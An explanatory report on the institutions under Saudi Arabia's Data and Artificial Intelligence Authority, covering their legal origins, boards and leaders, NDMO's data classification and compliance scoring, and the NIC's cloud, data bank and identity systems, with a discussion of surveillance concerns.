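# The three bodies under Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority: the National Data Management Office, the National Information Center and the National Center for Artificial Intelligence

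## How the 2019 royal order placed three bodies under one authority

The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) is the government agency in charge of data and AI in Saudi Arabia. King Salman created it by royal order on 30 August 2019. It is based in Riyadh, reports directly to the prime minister, and oversees three bodies. The National Data Management Office (NDMO) writes the rules that government agencies must follow in handling data and checks whether they comply. The National Information Center (NIC), a state computing body that dates from 1979, stores and manages the data. The National Center for Artificial Intelligence (NCAI) works on AI, though official descriptions are somewhat vague about what that work includes.

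On paper, NDMO regulates, NIC handles operations and NCAI works on AI. The legal basis for this division is uneven. NDMO's mandate is fairly well documented, and part of it predates SDAIA, but the public record contains hardly anything on what NCAI is supposed to do.

### Royal Order A/471, clause by clause

The founding text is Royal Order A/471, dated 29/12/1440 in the Islamic (Hijri) calendar. Amlak's *Royal Decrees* (2019) reproduces it in English, along with the other orders King Salman issued that day. The order has five clauses, the last of which sends it to the agencies that must carry it out.

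Clause one creates the authority, links it directly to the prime minister and gives it a board under the deputy prime minister. The prime minister appoints the board's members. Clause two creates NCAI and NDMO and attaches both to the authority. The order contains no other details about the two bodies and assigns them no tasks or powers.

The third clause moves the NIC, which already existed and had its own Cabinet resolution (number 495 of May 2018), under the new authority. The NIC continues to exercise "all its powers, tasks and responsibilities" until the authority, NCAI and NDMO have completed the legal steps they need to exercise theirs. This suggests that the NIC was already doing some of the work they would take over, since the clause would make little sense if their work were wholly new. Until those steps were complete, the NIC was the only one of the four institutions with working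 powers.

Clause four gave the Cabinet's experts, who draft its legislation, ninety days to prepare the organizational arrangements "in coordination with the National Information Center". Three other orders of the same day gave the experts similar tasks for the Riyadh development authority, the new industry ministry and the state auditor, but required them to consult "the relevant authorities", sometimes alongside a named body. The SDAIA order names only the NIC, so a center that was about to lose its separate standing had a privileged role in drafting the terms.

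In a separate order the same day, A/482, the king also appointed Abdullah Alghamdi director of the NIC. Alghamdi was a professor of software engineering at King Saud University who, according to Arab News' *Dr. Abdullah bin Sharaf bin Jamaan Al-Ghamdi*, had consulted for BAE Systems on military command and intelligence systems until 2010. He led the NIC during the first weeks of the drafting, but a successor was in place by October 2019. He is now SDAIA's president.

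### The first board

A further order, number 74167, named the board's first members. Ajel News' *New Saudi center for artificial intelligence and national data management* (2019) gives the same list as Amlak. There were eight of them below the chairman:

- the minister of interior
- the national security adviser
- the head of General Intelligence
- the head of State Security
- the minister of commerce and investment
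- the minister of finance
- the minister of communications and information technology
- the minister of economy and planning

Half the seats went to the security side of the state and half to the economic side. The king chose a different mix for the board of the Royal Commission for Riyadh City, which he appointed on the same day that summer. That board included the interior minister and the ministers responsible for transport, water and municipal affairs, but not the intelligence chief or the head of State Security.

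Security agencies most likely received four seats because SDAIA inherited the NIC, which had grown up under the Ministry of Interior. Arab News' *Tariq Al-Sheddi, head of the National Data Management Office* (2019) reports that Al-Sheddi, who supervised the NIC in 2018 and 2019, had earlier spent six years advising the director general of the Mabahith, the secret police. The agencies had an interest in who would control the NIC's systems after the move, and the seats gave them a strong voice in it. The economic ministers fit the other half of the authority's purpose, which became explicit in October 2020, when SDAIA launched the national data and AI strategy. The strategy aimed to attract about 75 billion riyals of investment and help create 300 startups by 2030, according to Saudipedia's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA)* (2025).

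The board included neither the ministers of health and education, whose fields generate a great deal of data about citizens, nor anyone from a university or research institute. Its membership looks much more like that of an agency for controlling and exploiting state data than that of one for AI research, though a list of members is weak evidence of what a board goes on to decide.

When Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chaired SDAIA's board in 2019, he was deputy prime minister and reported to the king, who was prime minister. The crown prince is now prime minister and, according to the Saudi daily Okaz, still chairs the board, so the authority answers to its own chairman.

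### Cabinet Resolution 292

The experts' ninety-day deadline was 28 November 2019. The Cabinet approved SDAIA's organizational arrangements on 24 December (27/4/1441 in the Hijri calendar). The Saudi Press Agency's *Custodian of the Two Holy Mosques Chairs Cabinet's Session* (2019) reports the approval in one sentence, as the thirteenth of fourteen decisions. Alkhafji News, a local outlet, adds that the Cabinet acted on a recommendation from the Council of Economic and Development Affairs dated 8/4/1441, in early December. The experts may therefore have finished roughly on time.

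This decision is Cabinet Resolution 292, which was meant to supply the details that A/471 had left out. The government does not appear to have published the resolution's text, so readers have to infer what it grants from how SDAIA and others describe the authority's powers.

For SDAIA itself, the best of these is the opening of its professional standards framework, *الإطار الوطني للمعايير المهنية للبيانات والذكاء الاصطناعي*. There the authority describes itself as the competent body for data (including big data) and AI, and as the national reference for everything to do with regulating, developing and handling them. It also claims original jurisdiction over operations, research and innovation in the sector. The framework cites A/471 as the order that founded the authority, but A/471 does not grant it this role or jurisdiction. The grant is probably in the resolution that set out the organizational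 arrangements.

According to Saudipedia's *National Data Management Office (NDMO)* (2021), the office sets policies, governance mechanisms, standards and controls for data and artificial intelligence, and monitors compliance once the rules are approved. This remit is usually traced to Resolution 292. Read literally, the remit makes NDMO the rule-maker for AI as well as for data, even though a sister body has AI in its name.

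NDMO's account of itself is narrower. A slide deck that the office prepared for agencies' data staff, the National Data Management Office's *ورشة عمل تعريفية لمكاتب البيانات في الجهات الحكومية* (an introductory workshop for government data offices), lists seven main tasks:

- regulating the data sector through standards, policies and controls
- drawing up a main strategy for national data
- giving advice
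- ensuring compliance, which for personal data extends to private companies and non-profit organizations
- settling disputes between public bodies that fall within its remit
- handling complaints about personal data protection
- building up skills in its field

None of the seven concerns AI. The deck mentions AI only as one of several technologies that complicate the protection of personal data. It dates from after the Personal Data Protection Law of 2021, so an early draft of the office's role cannot explain the omission. The omission suggests that the AI half of the remit had little place in the office's daily work at that point, though it may only reflect the audience, since data staff did not need a briefing on AI rules.

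No equivalent remit for NCAI or the NIC is public. Saudipedia's entry on SDAIA lists a task for NDMO and another for the NIC, which it calls the operator of government cloud services and the only entity with the right to store government data. It only names NCAI. The NIC did have the backing of Resolution 495, and A/471 preserved the powers it held at the time. It is impossible to tell whether Resolution 292 later reduced those powers without seeing its text.

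### The National Data Management Office before 2019

NDMO originated in Supreme Order 59766, a directive to government agencies dated 20/11/1439 AH (August 2018). Most accounts, including Saudipedia's, wrongly date the office to 2019 and attribute it to the order that founded SDAIA.

The order founded a state-level office for managing national data, which would set data policies and standards and a mechanism for compliance with them, according to the preamble of the Ministry of Municipalities and Housing's *اللائحة التنظيمية لوحدات البيانات البلدية والإحصاء في القطاع البلدي* (2022), a regulation for data and statistics units in city governments. An NDMO slide deck summarizes the order's ninth clause, which required every government agency to set up a data office under its most senior official. These data offices were modeled on the ones agencies already had for carrying out Vision 2030, the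 kingdom's economic reform program, and NDMO was to be their point of reference in all their work.

The main features of the present system, a central office that writes the rules and a unit in each agency that applies them, were set out in writing a year before SDAIA existed.

Najran University, in explaining the legal basis of its own data office, writes that Order 59766 established NDMO as an affiliate of the National Information Center. This is one sentence on a university's website, and the order's full text would be better evidence, but there are good reasons to believe it. The university set up its office in 2021, when NDMO and the NIC were already siblings under SDAIA, so it is unlikely to have mistaken the later structure for the original one. The claim also explains the third clause of A/471. If NDMO began inside the NIC, then the NIC held powers that would have to pass to a new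 body, and the king had reason to keep them in force until the handover.

On this reading, A/471 took NDMO out of the NIC and re-established it as the NIC's equal. It is less clear how much of an office existed before then. Al-Sheddi, whose appointment Arab News reported in October 2019, is the first head named in the public record, and SDAIA adopted its first five data governance policies only in September 2020. NDMO may have been little more than a clause in a directive until SDAIA was created. Everything known so far is consistent with NDMO being legally founded in 2018 and starting work in late 2019.

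According to the ministry's preamble, a second directive, Supreme Order 28379, tied NDMO organizationally to the chairman of SDAIA's board. The order is dated 3/5/1441, less than a week after Resolution 292. SDAIA's president oversees the NIC, which holds enormous amounts of government data and is subject to NDMO's rules. Reporting directly to the chairman gives NDMO some distance, at least formally, from the management that runs the NIC.

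The 2018 order remained in force after these changes. In July 2020 a follow-up, Supreme Order 63451, told agencies to set aside part of their budgets for the data offices and let NDMO set the qualifications for their staff, according to NDMO's slide deck. Compliance was slow. Najran University's president authorized its office in April 2021, more than two and a half years after the original instruction. Northern Border University made the equivalent decision in early 2023 (1444 AH), according to its *Data Management Office*, and gave both Order 59766 and Resolution 292 as its grounds. Agencies evidently treat the two texts as a pair, with the older one requiring the data offices and the newer one supplying SDAIA's organizational framework.

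### The heads of the three bodies

The careers of the other institutions' leaders show how central the NIC has been. Alghamdi went from the NIC to the presidency of SDAIA. Al-Sheddi, the NDMO's first known head, was the NIC's director general from 2014 to 2017 and later returned to the NIC as its supervisor.

NDMO's present head, Alrebdi Fahad Alrebdi, is a regulator by background, whereas Al-Sheddi came from the operating side. Alrebdi spent most of his career in bank cybersecurity and then served as deputy governor for policies and regulations at the National Cybersecurity Authority from June 2018 to May 2024, according to his speaker profile for LEAP, the Riyadh technology conference. Arab News lists his appointment among royal decrees that also gave SDAIA a new vice president, which means that the crown, rather than SDAIA's management, fills the post.

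Esam Al-Wagait became director of the NIC in October 2019. Arab News' *Esam Al-Wagait, director of Saudi Arabia’s National Information Center* (2019) reports that he had previously run the National Digitization Unit. There is no recent confirmation that he still runs the NIC. NCAI's chief executive is even harder to identify. Its deputy chief executive in September 2026 was Hotham Altwaijry, and LEAP's *Dr. Hotham Altwaijry* shows that he had also worked at the NIC as an assistant director for digital identity.

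| Body | Origin | Legal basis | Task | Current head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDMO | August 2018, apparently under the NIC; under SDAIA since August 2019 | Supreme Orders 59766 and 28379, Royal Order A/471, Cabinet Resolution 292 | Writes data rules and monitors compliance; remit also covers AI | Alrebdi Fahad Alrebdi, since May 2024 |
| NIC | 1979, under the Ministry of Interior; under SDAIA since August 2019 | Cabinet Resolution 495, Royal Order A/471 | Stores government data and runs government cloud services | Esam Al-Wagait, appointed October 2019; no confirmation for 2026 |
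| NCAI | August 2019, with SDAIA | Royal Order A/471 | AI work; no public remit | Chief executive unconfirmed; deputy is Hotham Altwaijry |

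## The National Data Management Office: rules for government data and how compliance is scored

NDMO issued its first broad set of rules on 1 June 2020, about five months after the Cabinet gave it the power to write them. The National Data Management Office's *National Data Governance Interim Regulations* (2020) has the Arabic word for "draft" on its cover. NDMO presented the rules as a stopgap "in anticipation of necessary legislation" and cited the first paragraph of article ten of Cabinet Resolution 292 as its authority. The regulations have five subjects, which NDMO kept when it turned them into policies:

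- **Data classification** sorts everything a public entity receives, produces or manages, including paper files and handwritten notes, by the harm that a leak could do.
- **Personal data protection** applies to private companies as well as the state, and to foreign organizations that process data about residents. It generally requires consent, but government entities may do without it for security purposes, to enforce another law or to meet a court's requirements.
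- **Data sharing** sets conditions for passing government data to another agency, a company or an individual. The parties need a legal basis and must settle how long the sharing lasts and who is liable.
- **Freedom of information** gives people a right to see unprotected government information, to learn why an agency refused a request and to appeal.
- **Open data** requires agencies to publish some of their unprotected data free of charge and in a form that computers can read.

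Only unprotected data can be published as open data or released under freedom of information rules, so an official who classifies data at too high a level prevents both.

### Four levels of classification

| Level | Impact of a leak | Privacy harm at this level | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | High: grave damage, hard or impossible to repair | A VIP's personal information, where the leak affects the national interest | Military plans, encryption keys for national infrastructure |
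| Secret | Medium: serious damage, hard to control in the short term | A VIP's personal information | Details of vital installations, diplomatic memorandums |
| Confidential | Low: limited, short-term damage | Anyone else's personal information | Medical files, salaries, vendor contracts |
| Public | None | None | National statistics, job advertisements |

Confidential data falls into category A if a leak would affect a whole sector, B if it would affect several entities or a group of people, and C if it would affect one entity or one person. Agencies must treat data as Confidential until they have classified it. The starting assumption is that data in "development" sectors is open unless there is a reason to protect it, while data in the political and security sectors is Top Secret unless there is a reason to lower the level.

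The process has seven steps. For example, a public hospital may have a list of outpatient appointments, with each patient's name, ID number, clinic and date. The hospital first enters the list in an inventory of all its data. It then assigns a "business data executive" to classify the list. This is a senior manager who knows the data well, in this case perhaps the head of the outpatient clinics.

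In the third step, the manager estimates how much a leak would harm the national interest, organizations, individuals and the environment. A leak would expose patients' personal information, which the regulations rate as low impact. Any other rating would have determined the classification level immediately, but a low rating leads to two more tests, which NDMO added to maximize the amount of Public data.

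The fourth step is a legal check. According to the law firm CMS, the Medical Practitioners' Law of 2005 protects information that practitioners obtain from patients, so releasing the list would almost certainly break the law. The list is therefore Confidential, probably in category B, and the manager can skip the fifth step, which weighs the benefits of release against the harm. A reviewer from the hospital's data office checks the decision within a month. Finally, the hospital marks the file, limits access to staff who need it and protects stored copies, securing electronic ones with encryption approved by the National Cybersecurity Authority.

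The result would be different if the hospital kept only the monthly number of appointments at each clinic. No patient would be exposed, but the figures might reveal embarrassingly long queues. The impact could still be low and no law would obviously forbid release, so the manager would reach the fifth step. The regulations count greater transparency as a benefit at that step, but both the manager weighing it and the reviewer work for the hospital that would be embarrassed.

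If the original list included one minister's appointment, the whole list would be classified as Secret, because exposing a VIP's personal information is a medium impact and a combined dataset takes the level of its most sensitive part. The regulations' definitions don't include "VIP", so much depends on the manager's judgment.

### The 191 specifications

In 2021 NDMO issued the Data Management and Personal Data Protection Standards, version 1.5 (the Standards), which cover much more of an agency's daily work with data. The Standards are divided into domains, which are fields of data management such as data quality. Each domain contains controls, which are groups of requirements, and each control contains specifications, the individual requirements that an assessor can check.

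There are 15 domains, 77 controls and 191 specifications. The fifteenth domain, data security, has no specifications of its own because the National Cybersecurity Authority writes the security rules and monitors compliance with them. NDMO gave the specifications priorities from 1 to 3, for the first, second and third years of implementation. NDMO's workshop deck for data offices breaks them down as follows:

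| Domain | Controls | Specifications | Priority 1 | Priority 2 | Priority 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data governance | 8 | 28 | 18 | 9 | 1 |
| Metadata and data catalog | 6 | 20 | 5 | 13 | 2 |
| Data quality | 4 | 13 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Data operations (storage) | 5 | 14 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Documents and content | 5 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Data architecture and modeling | 7 | 13 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Reference and master data | 6 | 18 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
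| Business intelligence and analytics | 5 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Data sharing | 8 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Data value realization | 4 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Open data | 5 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Freedom of information | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Data classification | 5 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Personal data protection | 5 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| **Total** | **77** | **191** | **76** | **98** | **16** |

The three priority totals add up to 190, not 191, because the data classification row lists ten specifications but assigns a priority to only nine (five in the first year, four in the second and none in the third). Every other row adds up. Either NDMO left one classification requirement without a year or the table has a misprint in that row. An agency that planned its work from the priority columns alone could miss a requirement.

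Governance and metadata account for 48 of the specifications, a quarter of the total, while freedom of information has nine.

### What data offices do

Each agency's data office is responsible for meeting these requirements. The workshop deck distinguishes offices in bodies that oversee others, such as ministries, from offices in the agencies below them. A ministry's office can draft data rules for its own sector, such as health or education, and submit them to NDMO for the board's approval. It also monitors the agencies under the ministry. Their offices apply the approved rules, maintain a catalog of their agency's data and report on compliance to the ministry's office.

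NDMO's plan for a new office allows 100 days for setting up, assessing the agency's data and planning. Implementation starts around day 85 and continues, along with measurement, until the end of the third year. The director has separate officers for data management, data access and personal data protection, as well as a legal adviser. The plan also includes a compliance officer, but NDMO chose to divide that officer's duties among the other staff in the first phase and activate the post later. It gave no reason, though the same presentation lists a shortage of Saudi specialists among the main challenges.

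### How NDMO scores compliance

NDMO explained the scoring in July 2023 in *الدليل الاسترشادي لقياس الامتثال*, a guide to measuring compliance with version 1.5 of the Standards. An agency scores 100% on a specification it has applied in full and 0% on one it has applied only partly or not at all.

Suppose an agency has met all 28 governance specifications. In freedom of information, it has finished three of the nine specifications and half-finished the other six. It scores 100% for governance but 33% for freedom of information, because half-finished work earns no credit. If such work earned half credit, the second score would be 67%.

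The guide provides for collecting these results by domain but gives no formula for combining them into an overall score. The choice of formula makes a large difference in the example, where the agency has met 31 of 37 specifications across the two domains, or 84%, but its two domain scores average 67%. Pooling the specifications favors an agency that does well in the domains with the most specifications, while averaging the domain scores gives freedom of information the same weight as governance. A sample dashboard in the workshop deck shows an invented agency with 82 of 191 specifications applied, which suggests pooling, although a mock-up is weak evidence of the final method.

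Agencies periodically assess their own compliance. The director of each agency's data office runs its data program and also leads the assessment. A subordinate body sends its results to the body above it. NDMO reviews the completed forms, then audits agencies of its choosing before approving the final results. It can demand evidence such as documents, system reports and log samples. An agency that falls short must take corrective action and inform NDMO or the body above it. The guide's answer on non-compliance does not mention a fine.

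All-or-nothing scoring prevents arguments over how much credit a half-written policy deserves, and an auditor can check an agency's claim against a list. For example, the guide requires a data management strategy to include performance indicators and a budgeted roadmap of three to five years. But an agency that has nearly finished every requirement gets the same score as one that has not started, and agencies have an incentive to complete the easy requirements first.

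Some of the requirements are very easy to meet. Eleven of the governance specifications concern the data office, its committee and its staff, and an agency can meet them with founding documents, appointment decisions and a list of names. The whole personal data protection domain has only ten specifications. Other specifications require more work. For the initial data quality assessment, an agency must profile its priority datasets and measure their quality, but the evidence is a report that it has done so, and the guide sets no minimum level of quality. A high score is therefore good evidence that an agency has set up the structures and processes for managing data, but much weaker evidence that its data is accurate or that citizens get answers to their requests.

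### Personal data and the 2021 law

The interim regulations define personal data as anything that could identify a person, alone or in combination with other information. The Standards, issued a year later, refer only to data that could identify a Saudi citizen, although millions of foreigners live in the country. Read literally, they would have allowed the hospital to meet all ten personal data specifications while ignoring its foreign patients' data. NDMO may not have intended this, since its own policy covered everyone living in the kingdom.

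The Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL) made the narrower definition much less important. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026*, a legal guide, describes the law as the baseline for any processing of personal data. NDMO's rules on classification and sharing still govern government data and non-personal data. If a dataset contains both personal and non-personal data, the PDPL applies to the personal part and NDMO's rules to the rest. The PDPL also applies to data without names if someone could reasonably identify the people in it. It could therefore apply even to the hospital's monthly totals, if a small clinic had only one or two patients in a month.

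Legal guides disagree about the law's dates, partly because it has several. The National Society for Human Rights, which reprints the text, dates Royal Decree M/19 to 9/2/1443 AH, or 16 September 2021. The official gazette, Umm al-Qura, published the law's 43 articles on 24 September 2021. Securiti, a privacy software company, says the law took effect on 14 September 2023. The first two dates are firm, but the law and its amendments would be a better source for the third than Securiti.

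SDAIA is the law's primary regulator. CMS describes it as acting "in tandem with" NDMO and calls the two together "the Authority". Since NDMO's tasks include checking companies and handling complaints, SDAIA most likely holds the legal power while NDMO does much of the work, but it is unclear which of them decides on penalties. The distinction may hardly matter to someone with a complaint, since NDMO is part of SDAIA, but it matters more when the complaint is about a system that SDAIA runs.

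The PDPL replaced temporary rules with a law for only one of the five subjects covered in 2020, personal data protection. NDMO was still working on laws for data classification and freedom of information when it prepared its workshop deck.

### The National Data Index

Compliance is now one part of a wider measure. SDAIA developed the National Data Index with the National Transformation Program, one of the programs that carry out Vision 2030, as Middle East AI News' *Saudi launches National Data Index* reports. The index has three components, described in Alriyadh Daily's *National Data Index Enhances Government Readiness for Data-Driven Development in Saudi Arabia*:

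- **Maturity**, which SDAIA measures with a questionnaire covering 14 domains and 42 criteria.
- **Compliance** with the 191 specifications.
- **Operational excellence**, which it measures on six platforms with 24 criteria.

The operational component could correct the compliance score's main weakness, because it draws on how agencies perform on working systems as well as on their documents. How much it helps depends on its weight in the final result, which neither account gives.

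The third cycle of the index covers 214 government entities, 110% more than the second, which implies that the second covered about 102. More than half of the entities are therefore new. If the average score falls, the new entities may be the reason, and comparing only the entities that took part in both cycles would be fairer.

The public learns of individual agencies' results mainly through awards. The General Authority for Military Industries (GAMI) announced that SDAIA had honored it for a "distinguished level of compliance" with data management practices, and NDMO's head presented the award. GAMI did not publish its score or the threshold for the distinction, so outsiders cannot compare it with other agencies.

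There is no confirmed successor to version 1.5 of the Standards. GAMI's announcement also refers to "2025 national controls and specifications", but the year probably refers to the round of assessment, because the index's third cycle still uses 191 specifications in 14 domains, as version 1.5 does. NDMO could still have changed the wording of some requirements without changing their number. SASO, the Saudi standards body, has drafted a classification standard with SDAIA called *Data Management*, but its relationship to NDMO's rules is unclear.

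### New uses for old data

The interim regulations allowed organizations to use personal data only for the purpose for which they had collected it. SDAIA later set terms for reusing data when it adopted general rules for secondary use on 25 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and AI Authority adopted General Rules for Secondary Use*. The rules cover requests for data between government agencies, and between agencies and private bodies, for research, development, innovation or the public interest.

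Okaz reports that applicants must have a legitimate non-profit purpose, take only the data they need and obtain the necessary approvals. Six principles govern the reuse, starting with privacy. Applicants can get the data through the Data Market platform or by other secure means. Requests that serve the public interest get priority. If the parties disagree, they can appeal to NDMO or seek its legal opinion.

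The non-profit condition is in tension with one of the rules' stated aims, which is to give entrepreneurs the data they need to innovate. A university hospital studying waiting times would clearly qualify for the appointment data. A start-up that wanted the same data to build a booking app probably would not, unless NDMO applies "non-profit" to the project rather than the company.

In 2026 SDAIA issued a separate policy on data monetization. According to GCC Business News' *SDAIA issues data monetization policy to boost Saudi data economy*, the policy extends to data that companies collect while working for the government and data that originally came from a government entity by any route. A contractor that ran the hospital's booking system would therefore have to follow the policy before selling anything it learned from the appointments.

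## The National Information Center: storing and running government data

The NIC runs many of the systems that hold the data NDMO regulates. Until 2019 it belonged to the security side of the state.

The National Information Center began in 1979 as the Computer Center, which built an information system for the Ministry of Interior, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia's NIC obtains star certification in cloud computing* (2019). It became the General Administration of Central Information a year later and took its present name in 1982. By 2019 it served other government agencies as well as the ministry.

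King Salman created the Presidency of State Security in 2017, and a decree moved the NIC and several special forces units into it, as GDN Online's *Saudi king sets up State Security Presidency* reports. Saudipedia's account omits this step and has the center passing directly from the Ministry of Interior to SDAIA. Officials presented the new agency as a restructuring that the late Prince Naif had proposed, while The New Arab's *Saudi national security overhaul grants monarch sweeping new powers* described it as a way for the king and his son to take direct control of counter-terrorism and domestic intelligence. The NIC was still part of State Security in June 2019, two months before SDAIA existed. That probably explains why the head of State Security received a seat on SDAIA's first board better than the center's older ties to the Ministry of Interior do.

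The Cabinet resolution on the center, number 495 of May 2018, also dates from the center's years under State Security. Its text does not appear to be public. The resolution may have given the center its cloud role, since the center's government cloud launched the same year, but the timing is the only evidence for this.

### Who may store government data

Saudipedia cites no law for its claim that only the NIC may store government data. The nearest thing to a legal source is a February 2019 draft of the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *KSA Cloud First Policy*, which gave the NIC a much smaller role.

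The draft barred civilian agencies from building or buying their own data centers, with some exceptions, and told them to consider cloud services for any new IT investment. The choice of cloud depended on how they had classified the data:

- **Top Secret and Secret** data had to go to a government provider, meaning the NIC. An agency could host it internally only if the NIC could not meet its technical requirements and the government's cloud office agreed.
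- **Restricted** data, the level that NDMO's regulations call Confidential, could go to an approved commercial provider if the data office consented. If it refused, the data went to the NIC.
- **Public** data could go straight to an approved commercial provider, with the NIC as a fallback.

Under these rules, the hospital could store its list of outpatient appointments in a commercial cloud with the data office's approval. If the list included a minister's appointment, it would be Secret and the hospital would have to store it with the NIC.

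The NIC's monopoly therefore covered only the top two levels, and even there the policy exempted the Ministry of Defense and State Security. State Security was the NIC's parent at the time, so civilian ministries would have handed their most sensitive data to a center under a body that was itself free to make other arrangements. Another version, the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Cloud First Policy*, calls the NIC the "primary" provider for government data, which also implies that there are others. Resolution 495 or 292 could contain a broader right, but on the published evidence Saudipedia's description is overstated.

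### The Deem government cloud

The NIC's cloud, Deem, rents servers to agencies and provides them with email, file storage and video meetings. The main argument for Deem was that it would reduce waste, since the government had more than 400 data centers in 2019 and many were underused. The ministry expected cloud migration to cut costs by about 30%, based on a general estimate from the research firm Gartner, not on results from Deem.

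SDAIA's spokesman told Al-Eqtisadiah that 213 government entities had finished moving their databases to Deem by September 2026 (*213 جهة حكومية سعودية تنقل قواعد بياناتها لـ "سحابة ديم" الحكومية*, 2026). Saudipedia's older figure was forty. The National Data Index's third cycle covered 214 entities, so Deem may now reach nearly every body that NDMO assesses, if the two lists are similar.

SDAIA has also expanded its data centers in Riyadh. Its president launched the projects with the NIC's director present, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA President Launches High-Capacity Technical Projects and Data Centers*. The new facilities can supply up to 65 kilowatts per cabinet, several times what ordinary servers need, which suggests that SDAIA was preparing to house AI chips. The announcement did not give the number of cabinets, so the total capacity is unknown. It also did not name the operator,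 which is probably the NIC.

### The National Data Bank and open data

Deem gives agencies somewhere to keep their data. The National Data Bank, established in August 2019, connects that data across agencies. It consists of six platforms, and the figures below come from the National Data Bank's website as of January 2026, except for the first:

| Platform | What it does | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Data Lake | Gathers data from many agencies' systems in one repository | 500+ systems (September 2026) |
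| Data Marketplace | Lets agencies obtain data from one another | 205+ entities registered |
| National Data Catalog | Describes what each system holds | 440+ systems |
| Reference Data Platform | Keeps common lists, so that agencies' records match | 70+ tables |
| Collaborative Data Labs | Let agencies experiment with the lake's data | 310+ reports |
| Open Data Platform | Publishes datasets for anyone to use | 15,500+ datasets |

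Most of these numbers have grown quickly. Saudipedia's *National Information Center* (2021) lists about 240 systems in the lake and 130 in the catalog. But the number of reference tables has fallen. An older project page at ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lists more than 300, over four times the current number. The NIC may have merged duplicates, which would be an improvement, or changed how it counts.

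Okaz reports that Saudi Arabia ranked first in the world in the 2024 Open Government Data Index. The Open Data Inventory, which assesses how complete and accessible official statistics are, ranked it 41st out of 197 countries for 2024. The two rankings measure different things, but the gap is a reason not to judge openness by the number of datasets.

In June 2026 SDAIA won a UN Public Service Award for the data bank and Estishraf, a platform that analyzes government data for senior officials. Akhbaar24's *سدايا تفوز بجائزة الأمم المتحدة للخدمة العامة 2026* (2026) reports the award and dates the ceremony in Tbilisi to 25 June. According to Saudipedia, the NIC develops and operates both platforms.

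### Nafath, Tawakkalna and one citizen's request

Citizens mostly use these systems through Nafath, which confirms their identity when they log in to a service, and Tawakkalna, which SDAIA launched during the pandemic and has since turned into a general app for government services.

Suppose a woman applies for housing support on a ministry's website. She enters her national ID number, and the site displays a two-digit number. In the Nafath app on her phone, she selects the same number and confirms with her face or fingerprint. Nafath then confirms her identity to the ministry's site. Someone who knows only her ID number cannot log in as her, although a fraudster might still call her and persuade her to select the number on his screen.

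The ministry now needs her salary, which the social insurance agency has on record. The ministry's system can request it through the Data Marketplace, using a standing connection between computer systems known as an API. NDMO's rules require a legal basis for the exchange. The insurance agency returns the figure, the ministry applies its income limit, and the woman sees the decision on the website or in Tawakkalna. The Data Lake probably plays no part, since an up-to-date figure is more useful here than a copy held for analysis. Real services vary, and some agencies may have direct connections that bypass the marketplace.

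The woman has dealt with only one ministry, but the NIC handled her login and the salary query, and Deem may host both agencies' databases. In principle, the NIC's records could show which services she uses and which agencies have looked her up. It is unclear how long the NIC keeps such records or who can see them.

Tawakkalna has by far the widest public reach of these systems. Akhbaar24's *"توكلنا" يتجاوز 30 مليار عملية خلال 7 أعوام* reports that in October 2026 it had more than 36.7 million registered users and offered over 1,800 services from 380 public, private and non-profit organizations. The number of users is roughly the population of the kingdom, though it includes visitors. The article also reports a total of 30 billion operations in seven years and an average of 88 million a day. That daily rate would produce 30 billion operations in less than a year, so it must describe recent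 use.

### What the NIC builds and runs

Official accounts usually credit all of this to SDAIA. Saudipedia's entry on the NIC is more specific, and makes it possible to assign most of the systems:

| System | The NIC's role |
|---|---|
| Deem | Develops and operates it |
| National Data Bank | Develops and operates it |
| Open data platform | Probably operates it, as part of the National Data Bank |
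| Nafath | Develops and operates it, though SDAIA gets credit for the launch |
| Tawakkalna | Unclear |
| Absher, the Ministry of Interior's services portal | Develops and operates it |

The NIC's role in Tawakkalna is unclear. *Tawakkalna app expands daily digital services for more than 36 million users* (Hassan, 2026) names SDAIA as the developer. The app was already in use when Saudipedia published its entry on the NIC in February 2021, so timing probably does not explain its absence from the list. The NIC may still host the app, since Deem serves the whole government, but there is no direct evidence of this.

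Absher shows that the center kept its old client after leaving the security services. In December 2025 Esam Al-Wagait, still the NIC's director, gave the keynote speech at the Absher Conference and praised the portal for placing first in a government ranking of digital services, according to Saudi Gazette's *NIC Chief* (2025).

### Surveillance concerns

Absher has drawn the best-known criticism of any of these systems. In early 2019 Human Rights Watch and other groups objected that male guardians could use it to grant or withdraw a woman's permission to travel abroad, and could receive a text message when she used her passport. The underlying problem was the guardianship law, but the app made the law far easier to enforce. US Senator Ron Wyden asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores. The Ministry of Interior dismissed the criticism as a campaign against the platform and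 said Absher served everyone in society, including women. That August the government allowed women aged 21 and over to travel without a guardian's permission.

The pandemic raised a different concern, the use of stored data for security work. Saudi Gazette reported that SDAIA ran a 24-hour operations center for the security and health sectors, which gave decision-makers nationally stored data. SDAIA's president explained the center's work to senior Ministry of Interior officials, and the authority presented it as part of the effort to contain the coronavirus. That purpose was legitimate, but the same arrangement could serve other purposes, and citizens would have to rely on NDMO to set the limits.

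### Operator and regulator under one board

The main argument for keeping NDMO and the NIC together is speed. When NDMO requires agencies to catalog their data, the NIC can build the catalog, and SDAIA can settle any conflict between the rule and the system. Two separate authorities might spend months negotiating. Keeping them together also helps create what NDMO's *National Data Governance Interim Regulations* call a "single source of truth". If the housing ministry and the insurance agency have different salaries on file for the same woman, an operator that serves both agencies and works alongside the regulator is well placed to reconcile the records.

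The argument against this arrangement is that NDMO has to judge another body within SDAIA. NDMO's own data classification rules include the principle of segregation of duties, under which the official who classifies a file is not the one who reviews the decision. SDAIA's structure does not apply this principle to its institutions. The board above both bodies originally included the interior minister and the heads of the intelligence and security agencies, whose organizations have an interest in access to the data. NDMO reports directly to the chairman, but this does not make it independent of the board.

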